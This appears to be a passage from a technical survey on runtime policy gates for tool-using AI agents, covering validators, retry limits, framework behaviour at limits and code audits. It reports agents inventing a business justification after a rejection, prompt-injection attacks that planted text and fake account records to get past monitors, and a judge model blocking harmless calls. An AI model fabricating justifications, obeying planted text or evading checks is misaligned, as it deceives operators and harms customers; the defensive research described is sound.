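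The gates also did not improve success where the tools already enforced the policy. On eight retail tasks whose tools reject forbidden calls, the success rate went from 62.5% without the gates to 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Part of the drop came from a bug that made one gate block corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates and tested them on the same 50 tasks, and the replication changed the seeds but not the tasks. They also didn't test whether a more forceful prompt would achieve the same gain. Their harness lets a call through if a gate crashes, so it wouldn't reliably enforce the rules in a real shop. These limitations don't undermine the main finding for this set of tasks, but the size of the gain may differ on others. On eight selected tasks with many forbidden actions, the same gates raised success by 30 points.

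### Refusal with and without guidance

Most failed checks in MANTRA came from missing calls, and Anand and colleagues found the right calls in the wrong order in only 2% of failed checks. A gate that only refuses calls cannot make an agent add a missing one. It can catch some omissions by refusing a call that depends on the missing one, but the agent still has to work out which call to make instead.

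Anand and colleagues tested whether it helps to tell the agent, as MENTOR does. They compared MENTOR with DynaGuard, AgentSpec and Progent, in which a language model writes restrictions and a program checks each call's arguments against them. The table gives the single-run success rate, averaged over four open-weight models and four sets of MANTRA tasks. A run succeeds if the agent's calls pass the benchmark's checks.

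| Guard (October 2026) | What it does when it refuses a call | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 45.6% |
| DynaGuard | Explains the refusal, sometimes wrongly | 36.4% |
| Progent | Applies rules that do not refer to earlier calls | 46.4% |
| AgentSpec | Applies rules that can read earlier calls, suggests nothing | 50.5% |
| MENTOR, advice as text | Quotes the rule and suggests a permitted call | 65.1% |

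AgentSpec is the fairest comparison, because Anand and colleagues generated its rules with the same procedure as MENTOR's. AgentSpec's refusals alone gained about 5 points and helped in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and task set, while MENTOR gained about 20 points and helped in all 16. The task with the forbidden business-class flight shows why AgentSpec gained less. It blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but suggested no alternative, and 5 runs ended without any flight.

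The 15-point gap cannot be attributed to guidance alone, because MENTOR also keeps the agent from finishing while duties remain open, reminds it of those duties after permitted calls, and uses a language model to interpret tool results written in prose. Anand and colleagues did not test MENTOR with only its suggestions removed. DynaGuard's poor result is also ambiguous, because a judge that misreads the manual would hurt performance even if its advice about the next step were perfect.

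In a cleaner comparison, though of a smaller change, Kamath and colleagues ran AGENT-C on Qwen3-8B with the same rules, once with backtracking and once with re-prompting. The agent completed 42.1% of retail tasks with backtracking and 36.5% with re-prompting. Compliance was 100% both times, so how a harness handles a refusal affects completion even when it blocks every violation.

A harness can also prepare the guidance in advance. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent writes a plan before it calls any tool, and a program verifier tests whether the plan can get stuck or break a rule. For example, the verifier rejects a plan to cancel a flight booking if it leaves out the required check that no flight has been flown. During the run, a monitor blocks calls that would break a rule, and the agent consults the plan to find another way forward. On 207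 tasks with four models, no run broke a rule, whereas the best alternative reached 93% compliance. Task success was 4.7 to 43.9 points higher than with the best alternative for each model and benchmark.

The monitor in this system would block the same calls without a plan, so the plan probably accounts for much of the gain in completed tasks. He and colleagues argue that a plan can also reveal before the first call that a sequence leads to a dead end, whereas a monitor would detect this only after the agent had taken steps it could not undo.

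Sah and colleagues report the worst results for enforcement. They ran 2,970 customer-service conversations with two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. A verifier, which used the same model as the agent, could reject each proposal and explain why. It intervened in up to 94% of conversations, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. After at least one intervention, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 21% of the simpler tasks, and success on the complex retail tasks was close to zero.

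These agents did receive explanations, so an explanation does not guarantee recovery. But the explanations came from a model no more capable than the one that made the mistake. The recovery rate also overstates the harm refusals do, because interventions are more likely in difficult conversations, which the agent might have failed anyway. The study is strong evidence against using a small model to supervise itself, but weaker evidence about a gate that checks the trace and reports the missing step.

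Even a gate's short refusal message contains some guidance. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that their gates return a reason, and that part of the improvement may come from that reason rather than from blocking the call. They leave to future work a test with uninformative refusals, which would separate the two effects.

### Consistency over five runs

Anand and colleagues use Pass^5 as their main measure because an average success rate doesn't show how often an agent fails a task that it can do. They run each task five times and count it as passed only if all five runs succeed. If each run of every task independently has a 90% chance of success, Pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The measure suits a refund desk, where the same request arrives many times and each customer gets only one run.

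| Tasks (October 2026) | GPT-5.4 mini | with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 | with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Simulated clinic | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 5 to 8 points, so the 3-point gain for Claude Haiku 4.5 on retail tasks could easily be chance. However, all eight comparisons show a gain.

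MENTOR seems to have made these two models more consistent without helping them solve new tasks. On the airline tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 67% of single runs both with and without the shield. The share of tasks it solved in all five runs rose from 55% to 64%, while the share it solved at least once fell from 75% to 70%. For GPT-5.4 mini on the clinic tasks, the share solved at least once fell from 95% to 86%. Most of these drops are within the margin of error, but one would expect this effect from a fixed rule, because it prevents the same mistake in every run if it is correct and blocks the right solution in every run if it is faulty.

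### Written advice and token masking

Advice in the conversation helps only if the model acts on it. Anand and colleagues describe a clinic task in which the agent must check the food inventory before it gives a patient food. Llama 3.1 tried to give the patient milk without checking first. MENTOR's prompt shield blocked the call and wrote out the inventory call the agent should make first. The model tried other actions instead, including another attempt to give the milk, and the patient went untreated.

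With the token shield, the model cannot write a masked tool name, so it no longer needs to follow advice. Llama 3.1 with the shield checked the inventory in the same task, found cheese and gave it to the patient. The table compares Pass^5 for this model.

| Llama 3.1 (October 2026) | No shield | Prompt shield | Token shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company operations | 6% | 21% | 38% |
| Simulated clinic | 21% | 9% | 42% |
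| Retail | 5% | 18% | 30% |
| Airline | 20% | 36% | 57% |

The apparent harm from the prompt shield in the clinic is doubtful, because another table in the paper gives the rate without a shield as 7% instead of 21%. The token shield outperforms the prompt shield in all four rows.

The token shield doesn't beat the prompt shield on every task, even with Llama 3.1. On the bank tasks of AgentOrca, that model had a Pass^5 of 0% without a shield, 76% with the prompt shield and 43% with the token shield. The healthcare tasks showed the same pattern. Llama 3.1 evidently could follow the written advice on these tasks, and masking worked less well there. Stronger models also tended to do better with the prompt shield. Gemma 4 reached 77% on company operations with the prompt shield and 57% with the token shield.

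Anand and colleagues do not explain why masking does worse than text advice when a model can follow the advice. Raising the probability of a tool name may push the model into a call before it has worked out the arguments. Developers can check whether the model makes the suggested call after the validator refuses one, and if it usually does, text advice is enough.

### What recorded traces leave out

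Running an agent hundreds of times is expensive, so some researchers apply a validator to existing traces. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues did this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), using two public collections of attacks. In AgentDojo, attackers try to hijack the agent by planting text in emails and other data. In STAC, a series of harmless-looking calls leads up to a harmful one. The team wrote five rules of the form "no risky action without an earlier approval", covering deletions, payments and similar actions, and had an existing monitoring program check the recorded calls.

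The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the AgentDojo attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o. They also flagged 29.3% of AgentDojo's harmless runs, so a business that used them to block requests would soon turn them off.

The high rate of false alarms comes mostly from the traces. A precedence rule can separate good runs from bad ones only if the required step can occur in the trace. AgentDojo's runs have a single user message at the start, so the user never gets a chance to approve anything, and a rule that requires approval before payment flags every payment. In τ-bench, by contrast, the agent must ask before it changes data, and Kekatos and colleagues found the user's permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations.

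Another rule used more of the trace and flagged only payments to someone who had not appeared in earlier account data. It cut false alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. An attacker could clear 94% of the payments this rule flagged by planting a line that looked like an account record. Kekatos and colleagues then accepted a payee only if it appeared in the result of a lookup that the agent itself had made. This stopped the tested attack with no loss of detection.

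A replay cannot measure how the agent would react to a refusal. Suppose a recorded run contains `find_customer`, `get_order` and `issue_refund`, and a gate would have refused the last call. The agent might then run `check_refund` and issue the refund, taking one extra turn. It might retry the same refund until the run ends, or grant store credit through a tool that no gate covers. The recording cannot show which would happen, because everything after the refused call was recorded without the gate. Kekatos and colleagues state that their false-alarm rate is only a proxy for the burden on users, since they never reran the blocked tasks. Their detection rates likewise measure alarms, not attacks that a gate would have stopped.

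*ActPlane* (2026), which enforces rules in the operating system, replays a recorded trace, then hands control to a live agent for up to five more tool steps and records whether the agent complies again after the refusal. This uses fewer resources than a full run and still shows how the agent reacts, but five steps may be too few to tell a slow recovery from a stall. The method also cannot show whether the agent eventually finishes the task.

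Replay is still useful for testing the rules themselves. A shop can run a new gate over last month's refunds and read every refusal. This would expose a gate that is wrong 40 times out of 42 before it affects a customer.

### Cost, and the effect on capable models

Checking a rule in code takes almost no time. *NOMOS* (2026) uses a program to compile written policies into gates that run in microseconds without calling a model. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a median server time of 0.19 milliseconds per decision with 32 agents running at once. In its tests on airline and retail tasks, average running time changed by less than 7% and the cost of model calls by less than 4%.

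More elaborate guards need more time and computing resources. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 333 seconds without a guard, 409 with AgentSpec, 480 with AGENT-C and 494 with DynaGuard, which also needed about 14 gigabytes of extra graphics memory for its judge. In MENTOR's tests, Progent raised the time per call for Llama 3.1 on company operations from 0.6 to 31 seconds because it has a language model revise the rules during the run. Sah and colleagues measured 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens with their verifier, although part of that increase comes from a planning step they added at the same time.

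The agent's additional work is often the larger expense. Gemma 4 proposed an average of 2.6 calls per retail task without a shield and 5.2 with MENTOR's prompt shield. Some of those calls are wasted proposals, but others are lookups that the manual requires and the agent used to skip, so a shop that wants every refund checked has to pay for them. MENTOR's own additions are cheap by comparison. The most expensive model that Anand and colleagues used to interpret requests and results cost at most 1.2 cents per task.

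A more serious objection is that enforcement hinders models that would have done the job properly without it. The two models whose compliance fell under block-and-warn were the two best at baseline, and Elkoussy and Perez say they have no principled account of when enforcement helps or hurts. Since their rules also forbid some harmless changes of order, a warning could distract a model that was on its way to the right answer. That explanation is a guess, and it has to account for Qwen3.5-397B doing best of all under the stricter soft-block.

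Other results contradict the general form of the objection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 completed slightly more tasks with AGENT-C than without it. Reddy and colleagues also tested their gates on GPT-5.2, whose success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. They call this result suggestive because they did not repeat it and the lower end of the confidence interval for the increase is close to zero. But the gates blocked a call in 43 of 250 runs, so the more capable model was still proposing changes that broke the policy.

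More capable models have less to gain. On AgentOrca's bank tasks, MENTOR's prompt shield raised Pass^5 from 0% to 76% for Llama 3.1 but only from 82% to 90% for Qwen3.6. A false refusal harms a strong model's results at least as much as a weak one's, because the blocked run was more likely to succeed. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, results worsened on three tasks where gates refused calls. Reddy and colleagues chose those gates for GPT-4o-mini, and they advise re-auditing each gate for every new model.

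## What agent software does when retries or iterations run out

Each rejection by the validator uses up an attempt, a turn or a tool call. Some agents reach their limit through rejected calls alone, and the harness must then end the run, hand it to a person or let something through.

### How agents get stuck

In the simplest retry loop, the agent proposes the same blocked call again and again. This seems to be uncommon when nobody is pressing the agent to break a rule. Elkoussy and Perez found that agents rarely kept proposing a blocked call in their arithmetic procedures. But their enforcement layer recorded about 61,000 events for argument rules and 63,000 for sequence rules, or roughly 25 per run over the 5,040 runs with enforcement. One call can break several rules, so the number of refused calls was probably lower, but an agent can apparently be refused many times without repeating the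 exact same call.

An agent can also alternate between two blocked calls. For example, if `get_delivery_status` and `check_refund` each require the other first, an agent that obeys every refusal message will propose them in turn until the run ends.

An agent is certain to loop if no call can satisfy the validator. Anand and colleagues describe a task in which an agent running Gemma 4 had to book an economy flight, reusing the passenger and payment details from an earlier reservation. DynaGuard, the language-model judge, blocked all 50 calls the agent proposed, including lookups that change nothing. Each time, its stated reason was that the agent must first list the planned action and get the user's confirmation, but the rule it cited covers only actions that update the booking database. The agent cycled through three lookups, and after 45 calls the harness sent an instruction to finish. The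 agent proposed four more lookups instead, and the run ended with no booking and no closing report.

In another run, the agent had installed software and archived the security scan, as the manual required. DynaGuard kept blocking the end of the run because it classified the archiving as still pending. More attempts cannot help in either case, because the error is in the validator.

### Getting out of a loop

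The easiest remedy is a refusal message that names the missing step, such as "Run check_refund for order A17 first." Some frameworks let developers write their own refusal messages. OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide to the company's agent kit as of early 2026, shows how to replace the standard text the model receives when a human reviewer rejects a call. The example message tells the model to ask for confirmation or propose a safer alternative.

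A rejection message should name a missing call rather than a missing fact. In Anand and colleagues' travel task, unguarded agents often invented an urgent business reason after the booking tool's rejection showed that they needed one. MENTOR suggested an economy flight without mentioning urgency. Only one run with MENTOR contained an invented reason, and MENTOR blocked that call. A refund gate that replies "reason for refund missing" similarly encourages the model to invent a reason. If the reply names a missing `check_refund` call instead, the model cannot fake that call in the harness's trace.

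If the message doesn't help, the harness can count identical proposals across the whole run. Gemma 4 rotated through three lookups, so a detector that compared each call only with the previous one might never have fired. Stopping at the third identical proposal would have ended that loop by the seventh call.

In the software task, the gate should refuse `install_software` before the security scan and allow the same call, with the same arguments, after it. The harness should therefore reset the counter when the missing step succeeds. Resetting it after any successful call would let an agent look up the order between attempts and continue indefinitely.

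A separate cap on each rule catches agents that vary their arguments, for example by proposing a refund of $50 and then one of $49. A harness could combine both counters:

```
when rule r refuses call c:
    identical[c] = identical[c] + 1
    broken[r]    = broken[r] + 1
    if identical[c] = 3 or broken[r] = 5:
        stop the run and hand it to a person
when the step that r requires succeeds:
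    reset the counts for r and for the calls it refused
```

The numbers are illustrative. A cap that is too low also stops agents that would have recovered, as Elkoussy and Perez found when they ended runs after three violations of one rule.

Retrying after a pause can help when a tool fails, but not when a gate refuses the call. A payment service that times out may work again in a minute, but a missing approval will still be missing. For tool failures, Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* recommends an automatic cut-off for every external service, for example after five timeouts in a row or when half of all calls within 60 seconds fail. After a pause of perhaps 30 seconds, the harness tests the service again. If an error is temporary, the harness should retry with growing, slightly randomized pauses.

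AWS also recommends falling back from the main tool to a second tool, then to a reduced service, and finally to a person. For the refund shop, any second payment tool needs the same gate as `issue_refund`. Otherwise, an outage would let the agent bypass the check.

Handing a case to a person is often the right way to end a loop. Kamath and colleagues tested a case in which a customer wanted a refund sent to a PayPal account instead of the credit card used for the purchase. The customer was scripted to complain about the policy but not to accept a transfer to a human agent. With AGENT-C's rules in force, the agent refused the PayPal refund and transferred the case anyway.

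However, staff have to handle each hand-off. If 12.2% of runs stalled, as in the earlier calculation with a stubborn model, a shop with 1,000 refund requests a day would hand 122 of them to staff. At that volume, fixing the refusal messages would probably cost less than hiring more people.

### What three research systems do at the limit

AGENT-C limits the number of attempts at each call. If no attempt complies with the rules, it runs a tool called `emit_error` in place of the forbidden call. This tool changes nothing and returns a message with the possible reasons for the failure, which the model reads on its next turn. The forbidden call does not run, however low the limit is.

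The run continues after an error call. Kamath and colleagues' algorithm sets no limit on these errors, so a model could keep producing them until some outer limit stops it. If a run ends with a required action still not done, AGENT-C returns no closing text, so the customer is never wrongly told that the work is complete.

MENTOR can block unsafe calls throughout the run, but after a preset number of calls it can no longer stop the agent from finishing. On the MANTRA tasks, that number was 25. Anand and colleagues give 40 calls as the overall limit for these tasks, although the run with DynaGuard went on to 50. On AgentOrca, the preset number and the overall limit were both 200, so MENTOR could stop the agent from finishing until the run reached its limit.

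On MANTRA, then, the harness kept enforcing the precedence rules after 25 calls but stopped enforcing the completion duties. That is reasonable in a benchmark, because the scorer checks the trace afterwards. In a shop, an agent could turn a customer down after its 25th call without having run `check_refund`, and the harness would accept the answer. The shop would at least have to mark such runs as incomplete.

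In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested their Dual-Loop system, which lets the agent act even when validation fails. One language model, the planner, writes a plan of tool calls. Another, the verifier, checks it for missing prerequisites, values that no earlier step supplies and similar faults. If the verifier rejects the plan, the planner revises it, up to five plans in total. If the verifier rejects all five, the agent starts work without an accepted plan.

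Under this rule, the agent proceeds without an approved plan after five rejections, even though a task that has produced five faulty plans is more likely than most to go wrong. If all five plans for a refund left out `check_refund`, the agent could still call `issue_refund`. Rezaeian and colleagues do not report how often the verifier rejected all five plans.

Letting the agent proceed after the last rejection makes sense for the study, which needed a result for every task and ran on simulated tools that rejected many invalid calls themselves. It would be dangerous with a payment tool that accepts any existing order number. A shop that uses a plan check to enforce call order has to end the run or call in a person after the last rejection, unless a gate on the payment still checks the trace.

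### Separate budgets for checking and acting

Dual-Loop counts rejected plans and tool use separately. Validation allows up to five plans, and the agent then gets ten rounds of tool use, however many plans the verifier rejected. With a shared budget of ten, seven correct refusals would leave the refund agent three calls for a procedure that needs four, and the customer wouldn't get a refund.

Counting tool calls and validation attempts separately also helps a developer find out why a run didn't finish. An agent that used up its tool calls on useful work may need a higher limit, while one that used up its validation attempts probably has a faulty rule or an unhelpful refusal message. In both cases the harness should stop without letting a forbidden call through.

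A budget that is too small can itself cause a loop. In AGENT-C's backtracking algorithm, each argument the model writes uses one unit of an inner budget, even if the argument is valid. If `issue_refund` had six required arguments and the budget were five, every attempt would fail and return an error to the model.

Rezaeian and colleagues' results show both the benefits and the limits of plan checks for agents. They measured the share of runs in which every tool call was executable, meaning that the tool exists, the arguments fit, the required data and conditions are in place, and the simulated environment accepts the call. Their tests used BFCL, a benchmark of function calls over several turns, and airline and retail tasks from τ³-bench, the successor to τ²-bench.

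| Agent using GPT-5.4 (2026) | BFCL: succeeded | BFCL: every call executable | Airline and retail: succeeded | Airline and retail: every call executable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 61% | 69% | 43% | 95% |
| Plan written but not enforced | 78% | 78% | 46% | 94% |
| Unchecked plan that guides the agent | 94% | 47% | 51% | 93% |
| Checked plan (Dual-Loop) | 94% | 94% | 46% | 93% |

Checking the plan doubled the share of BFCL runs without an invalid call but did not change the success rate. It brought no clear benefit on the airline and retail tasks. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that a plan goes out of date when a customer adds information or the database changes, but they did not test this explanation. Checking each call just before it runs would avoid this problem.

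The BFCL runs also show why a harness should not stop at the first failure. With an unchecked plan, 106 of 200 runs contained an invalid call, and 93 of those still succeeded. A harness that stopped at the first invalid call would have ended those 93 runs early. Without a plan, 61 runs contained an invalid call, and none of them succeeded. The right number of retries therefore depends on the agent, and a developer can estimate it by counting how often runs with one, two or three failures still finish.

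Allowing more validation attempts can also use far more tokens and time for little benefit. In a separate test on the airline and retail tasks, allowing one plan added about 700 tokens and 43 seconds per task compared with an unchecked plan, while allowing up to five added about 41,000 tokens and 177 seconds. Neither setting measurably changed the share of runs without an invalid call.

In one setting of that test, the harness sent the agent a message that its plan had been accepted, although nothing had checked it. The success rate fell by 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 14.0). This is one experiment with one model, but it gives a reason beyond honesty not to label an unchecked plan as approved when the attempts run out.

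### What frameworks return

General agent frameworks usually limit turns or calls without tying the limit to a particular rule. LangGraph, LangChain's library for building agents as graphs of steps, stops with an exception when a run has used up its steps (LangChain, *GraphRecursionError*). LangChain builds its own agents on LangGraph (LangChain, *langgraph 1.2.24*) and also offers add-ons that cap model calls (LangChain, *ModelCallLimitMiddleware*) and tool calls. OpenAI's kit raises a `MaxTurnsExceeded` exception. FFAI, a small Python library, instead returns an ordinary result with a status label (FFAI, *agent*).

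| Limit | Default behaviour at the limit | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph: graph steps | Exception | The graph tracks its remaining steps and stops early |
| LangChain: model calls | The run ends | Exception |
| LangChain: tool calls | The extra calls fail and the run continues | Exception, or the run ends |
| OpenAI: turns | Exception | A handler returns a fixed output |
| FFAI: tool rounds, 5 by default | Result labelled "max_rounds_exceeded", with a record of the calls | None documented |

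LangChain's caps on model and tool calls have no default number, so the developer has to choose one. The same number can also allow different amounts of work in different frameworks. A reply in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a discussion of LangChain's JavaScript version begun by nirgi, explains that LangGraph counts "supersteps", or rounds of graph execution. If one node calls the model and another runs the tools, each turn with a tool call uses two supersteps. The four refund steps and the closing message then need nine, whereas Anthropic's kit would count four turns.

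LangChain advises developers to look for a cycle if a run hits LangGraph's limit unexpectedly. For complex graphs, it suggests a higher limit and gives 1,000 as an example. Raising the limit is useful if the agent is still making progress, but if a faulty validator blocks every call, the run only takes more steps before it fails.

An exception can also lose work the agent has already done. One developer, nirgi, wanted to stop an agent early because the LangGraph exception appeared to discard its partial response. An older LangChain guide, *How to return state before hitting recursion limit*, offers a solution in which the graph keeps a value called `remaining_steps` and finishes while it can still return its state.

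A developer using OpenAI's kit reported a similar problem in *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*. The agent had apparently completed some work, but the developer could not retrieve the last tool result, and running one more round raised the same exception. According to a 2025 copy of OpenAI's reference, the kit's exceptions have a `run_data` field that can hold the input, the model's responses and the new items from the run. A program may therefore be able to recover the partial record from this field, but the field starts out empty, so the program also has to handle the case where there is no data.

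OpenAI's alternative is a handler that returns a prewritten message. The guide's example reads "I couldn't finish within the turn limit. Please narrow the request." The customer learns about the limit but not what the agent did before reaching it. If the agent had already paid the refund, the message would encourage the customer to ask again. The example also leaves the message out of the conversation history, so the model may not see it when the customer replies.

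LangChain's cap on tool calls can affect the order of calls. By default, it blocks the tool that has reached its cap and lets the agent continue with others. Suppose a developer caps `check_refund` at three calls per run to save money, and a customer asks for refunds on four orders. The agent can't check the fourth order, but it can still call `issue_refund` for it unless a gate blocks payment on unchecked orders.

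The limit can apply to each run or to the whole conversation. A per-run limit resets when the customer writes again, so a customer who keeps asking can restart the same loop indefinitely. A per-conversation limit prevents this, but it also cuts off a customer who comes back with a new, legitimate request.

FFAI's result is the easiest of these for a program to handle, because it contains the status, each call's arguments and result, and any error. However, the result type sets the status to "success" unless the program provides another value. In similar software, "unfinished" would be a safer default, because if a developer forgets to set the status, an incomplete run won't be reported as a success.

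### A limit reached just before check_refund

Suppose the refund agent is limited to four turns with tool calls. The model first proposes `issue_refund`, and the gate refuses. The model then calls `find_customer`, `get_order` and `get_delivery_status`. That uses all four turns, so it can't make the next call, `check_refund`.

The harness could force a final answer by removing the tools and asking the model for a closing message. The model can't issue a payment without tools, but it has read the order and the customer's complaint, so it may write "Your refund has been approved" or "This order does not qualify" even though no check took place. A final-answer gate could reject both messages, but the model would have no turn left to run the check. The harness would then have to send a fixed message, so it could do that from the start instead of asking the model for one.

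Raising an exception avoids the false message, but the customer gets an error page unless the surrounding program catches the exception. Many programs automatically restart a failed job, and the new run would have the same prompt and the same four turns. It might succeed if the model happened to avoid its first mistake, but it might also fail in the same way, and each restart costs as much as a full run.

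A labelled partial result with a hand-off keeps what the agent found and makes the gap visible:

```
status:      unfinished (turn limit reached)
completed:   find_customer, get_order, get_delivery_status
refused:     issue_refund for order A17 (no approval)
not run:     check_refund
money paid:  none
next step:   employee runs check_refund for order A17
```

The harness should fill in this record from the trace, not from the model's summary. The message to the customer can come from a template: "We have not yet decided on your refund. A colleague will review it." Ending the run in a safe, clearly labelled state like this is called graceful degradation. The employee's payment screen needs the same gate as the agent's tool. Otherwise, a busy employee may see three completed steps and pay the refund.

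Because `check_refund` needs only the order number and changes nothing, the harness can run the check itself after the limit and add the result to the record, so that the employee only has to confirm the payment. A developer could also reserve one turn for the check in advance. Neither option works for a step that needs information only the customer has.

A labelled hand-off is the best of these endings for a shop with staff to receive it. An exception may be enough for an internal batch job with nobody waiting, as long as the log keeps the trace and the job does not restart after a payment.

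### Stopping in the middle of a transaction

Stopping was safe in that example because the agent had only read data. Elkoussy and Perez warn that ending a run partway through a multi-step transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. They could not measure this harm because their tests used arithmetic tools, which leave nothing to undo. They conclude that whether to block, warn, undo or call a person after a violation depends on the application.

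Suppose `issue_refund` pays the customer and another tool, `close_return`, marks the order as refunded. If a run reaches its limit between the two calls, the customer has the money but the order isn't marked as refunded. When the customer writes again, a new run may check the order, receive a genuine approval and pay a second time, even though the gate works correctly in both runs.

A cap on one tool can also leave a transaction half finished. A model may request `issue_refund` and `send_receipt` in the same reply. If `issue_refund` has reached its cap, LangChain's default blocks it but lets `send_receipt` run, so the customer gets a receipt for a refund that was never issued. A precedence rule that requires a successful refund before each receipt would prevent this. LangChain also has an option to end the run when a tool reaches its cap. In the Python version, this option skips the other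 pending calls. In version 1.4.0 of the JavaScript library, according to LangChain, it raises an error if the model requested several calls at once.

The safest remedy is to combine the steps in one tool. If the same tool pays the refund and updates the order, the agent cannot reach its iteration limit between them. When both changes are in the same database, the tool can make them in one transaction, so either both happen or neither does. A payment through an outside bank cannot be part of that transaction, so the tool should send the bank the same reference each time it requests that refund. A bank that supports such references recognizes a repeated request and does not pay twice.

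Where the steps must stay separate, the harness can check how many turns remain before starting the first. If `issue_refund` and `close_return` need two turns and only one remains, the harness should refuse the refund and hand over the case before anything has changed. In LangGraph, it can use the count of remaining steps for this check. The developer should add a margin for a refused or failed call, since two turns are enough only if both calls succeed on the first try.

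An iteration limit should also apply only to the model's proposals, so that the harness can still clean up after the limit is reached. If a run ends with money reserved but not sent, ordinary code can complete the transfer if the trace contains the approval, and cancel the reservation otherwise. This code needs its own time limit and alarm, because cancelling can also fail.

Timeouts are harder to handle because a payment may have gone through without the harness receiving confirmation. AWS's general advice to retry temporary errors suits a lookup, but repeating a payment is safe only if the payment service detects duplicates. Otherwise, the harness should check the status of the first payment with the service before doing anything else. OpenAI's guide lists integrations with Temporal, Restate and DBOS, which support long-running agents, and describes DBOS as preserving progress across failures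 and restarts. With saved progress, the agent doesn't have to start over, but if the program crashed after sending the payment and before recording the reply, only the payment service has a record of the outcome.

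## Surveys of agent source code and the checks they find missing

Surveys of published agent code find that checks are common but often cover only some cases or routes, so they may not enforce a prompted order. The most detailed evidence comes from Weng and colleagues, whose October 2026 survey covers 496 call sites in 40 popular open-source agents, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. A call site is a place in the code that sends a request to a model and acts on the reply.

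### How to look for a check that isn't there

Reading a program shows which checks it has, but a missing check leaves nothing in the code to find. People who read the code first also tend to overlook whatever its developers overlooked. Weng and colleagues therefore split the work among four language-model agents, each of which saw different material:

1. The first read the code and described what the model call must achieve, without mentioning the existing checks.
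2. The second saw only that description and listed the constraints the call needs. It could include a constraint only if it could describe a failure that would happen without it, and only if the constraint would not reject legitimate behaviour.
3. The third saw only the code and listed the constraints it contains.
4. The fourth compared the two lists.

For the refund agent, the first description might read "choose the next step for a refund request, so that the shop pays only approved refunds". From this, the second agent would derive two constraints: the chosen tool must be one the harness offered, and a payment needs approval for the order being refunded. If the third agent found only a check that the reply is a well-formed tool call, the fourth would mark both constraints as missing.

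Three of the paper's authors reviewed the results and made 17,428 judgements. Those who reviewed the needed constraints did not see the code either, and they agreed closely (0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Still, a model proposed the list of needed constraints and people corrected it, so other analysts might produce a somewhat different one. The first agent's descriptions may also include some of the code's design choices. Reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for this, but excluding them changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point.

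### Many checks, few complete sets

A model's reply can contain several outputs, such as a tool call and a summary. Of the 917 outputs in the survey, 48% reach control flow or execution, meaning they help decide what the program does next or run as code. Of these, 73% take effect before anyone sees them.

Weng and colleagues sorted the constraints by when they apply.

| Phase | Existing constraints that code enforces | Needed constraints that are unmet |
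|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 99% | 62% |
| In the prompt | 33% | 47% |
| After the reply | 97% | 72% |

The other 67% of prompt constraints are stated in the prompt, but the program does not enforce them. Code cannot test some of these, such as an instruction to reason carefully. But it could check 268 of them, in 27 of the systems, such as the maximum length of a list or the set of allowed names.

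Programs enforce nearly all the constraints they have for the phase after the model replies, yet this phase has the largest share of unmet needs. The existing checks mostly deal with the form of a reply. The survey found 557 constraints that extract or tidy the usable part of a reply and 479 that handle errors and retries, but only 114 that compare a value with an allowed set or range. A check of form would accept a well-formed `issue_refund` call even if the order had not been approved.

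Across all phases, 63% of the 2,699 needed constraints are unmet. The program only partly covers 39% of the total, omits 15%, permits what another 5% forbid, and enforces 4% too late or too weakly. Code checks something both before and after the call at 82% of call sites, but only 5.3% of sites meet every constraint they need.

The 5.3% figure is strict because it requires every needed constraint to be met. Each task that a call performs needs a median of four constraints. If each held independently with the average probability of 37%, only about 2% of tasks would meet all four (0.37⁴). The median call site meets a third of its constraints, which better describes typical code. The gap between 82% and 5.3% mainly shows that counting an agent's guards is a poor way to judge it. Call sites whose outputs steer the program do only slightly better, with 5.8% meeting all their constraints.

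These figures cover constraints of every kind, including limits on input length and rules about empty replies, and the survey does not report ordering constraints separately. They therefore don't imply that 95% of agents would pay an unchecked refund. In one case that closely resembles a missing precedence rule, the coding agent Codewhale can run Python code from a model's reply after checking that the reply contains code, but without checking that anyone approved running it.

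*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined the routes to sensitive actions, the controls on them and the tests in 157 open-source agent projects. In 152 projects, an agent could gain similar powers by several routes. Of these projects, 142 had some form of approval or authorization, but developers did not always apply the controls consistently across equivalent routes.

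Dai and colleagues recorded whether a control exists, not whether it works. They treat the risky situations they list as candidates for review rather than confirmed faults. Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and Goose appear in both surveys, so the samples are not independent. Both surveys cover only popular open-source projects, and a company's private refund system might have stricter reviews or less outside scrutiny.

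### A check that covers only the main route

Weng and colleagues found 101 gaps in 28 systems where a check applies on the main path but not on others. SWE-agent, for example, enforces its limit of one action per reply for only one of the reply formats it accepts. GPT Researcher's developers had fixed a security fault in two parts of the program that display model text but missed it in a third.

The refund shop could make the same mistake by putting its gate in the chat program. If a nightly job also reads refund emails and calls the payment function directly, those payments bypass the gate. The shop can fix this by putting the gate inside the payment function, which both programs call. More generally, Dai and colleagues recommend that developers define controls by the protected action or asset instead of by the interface.

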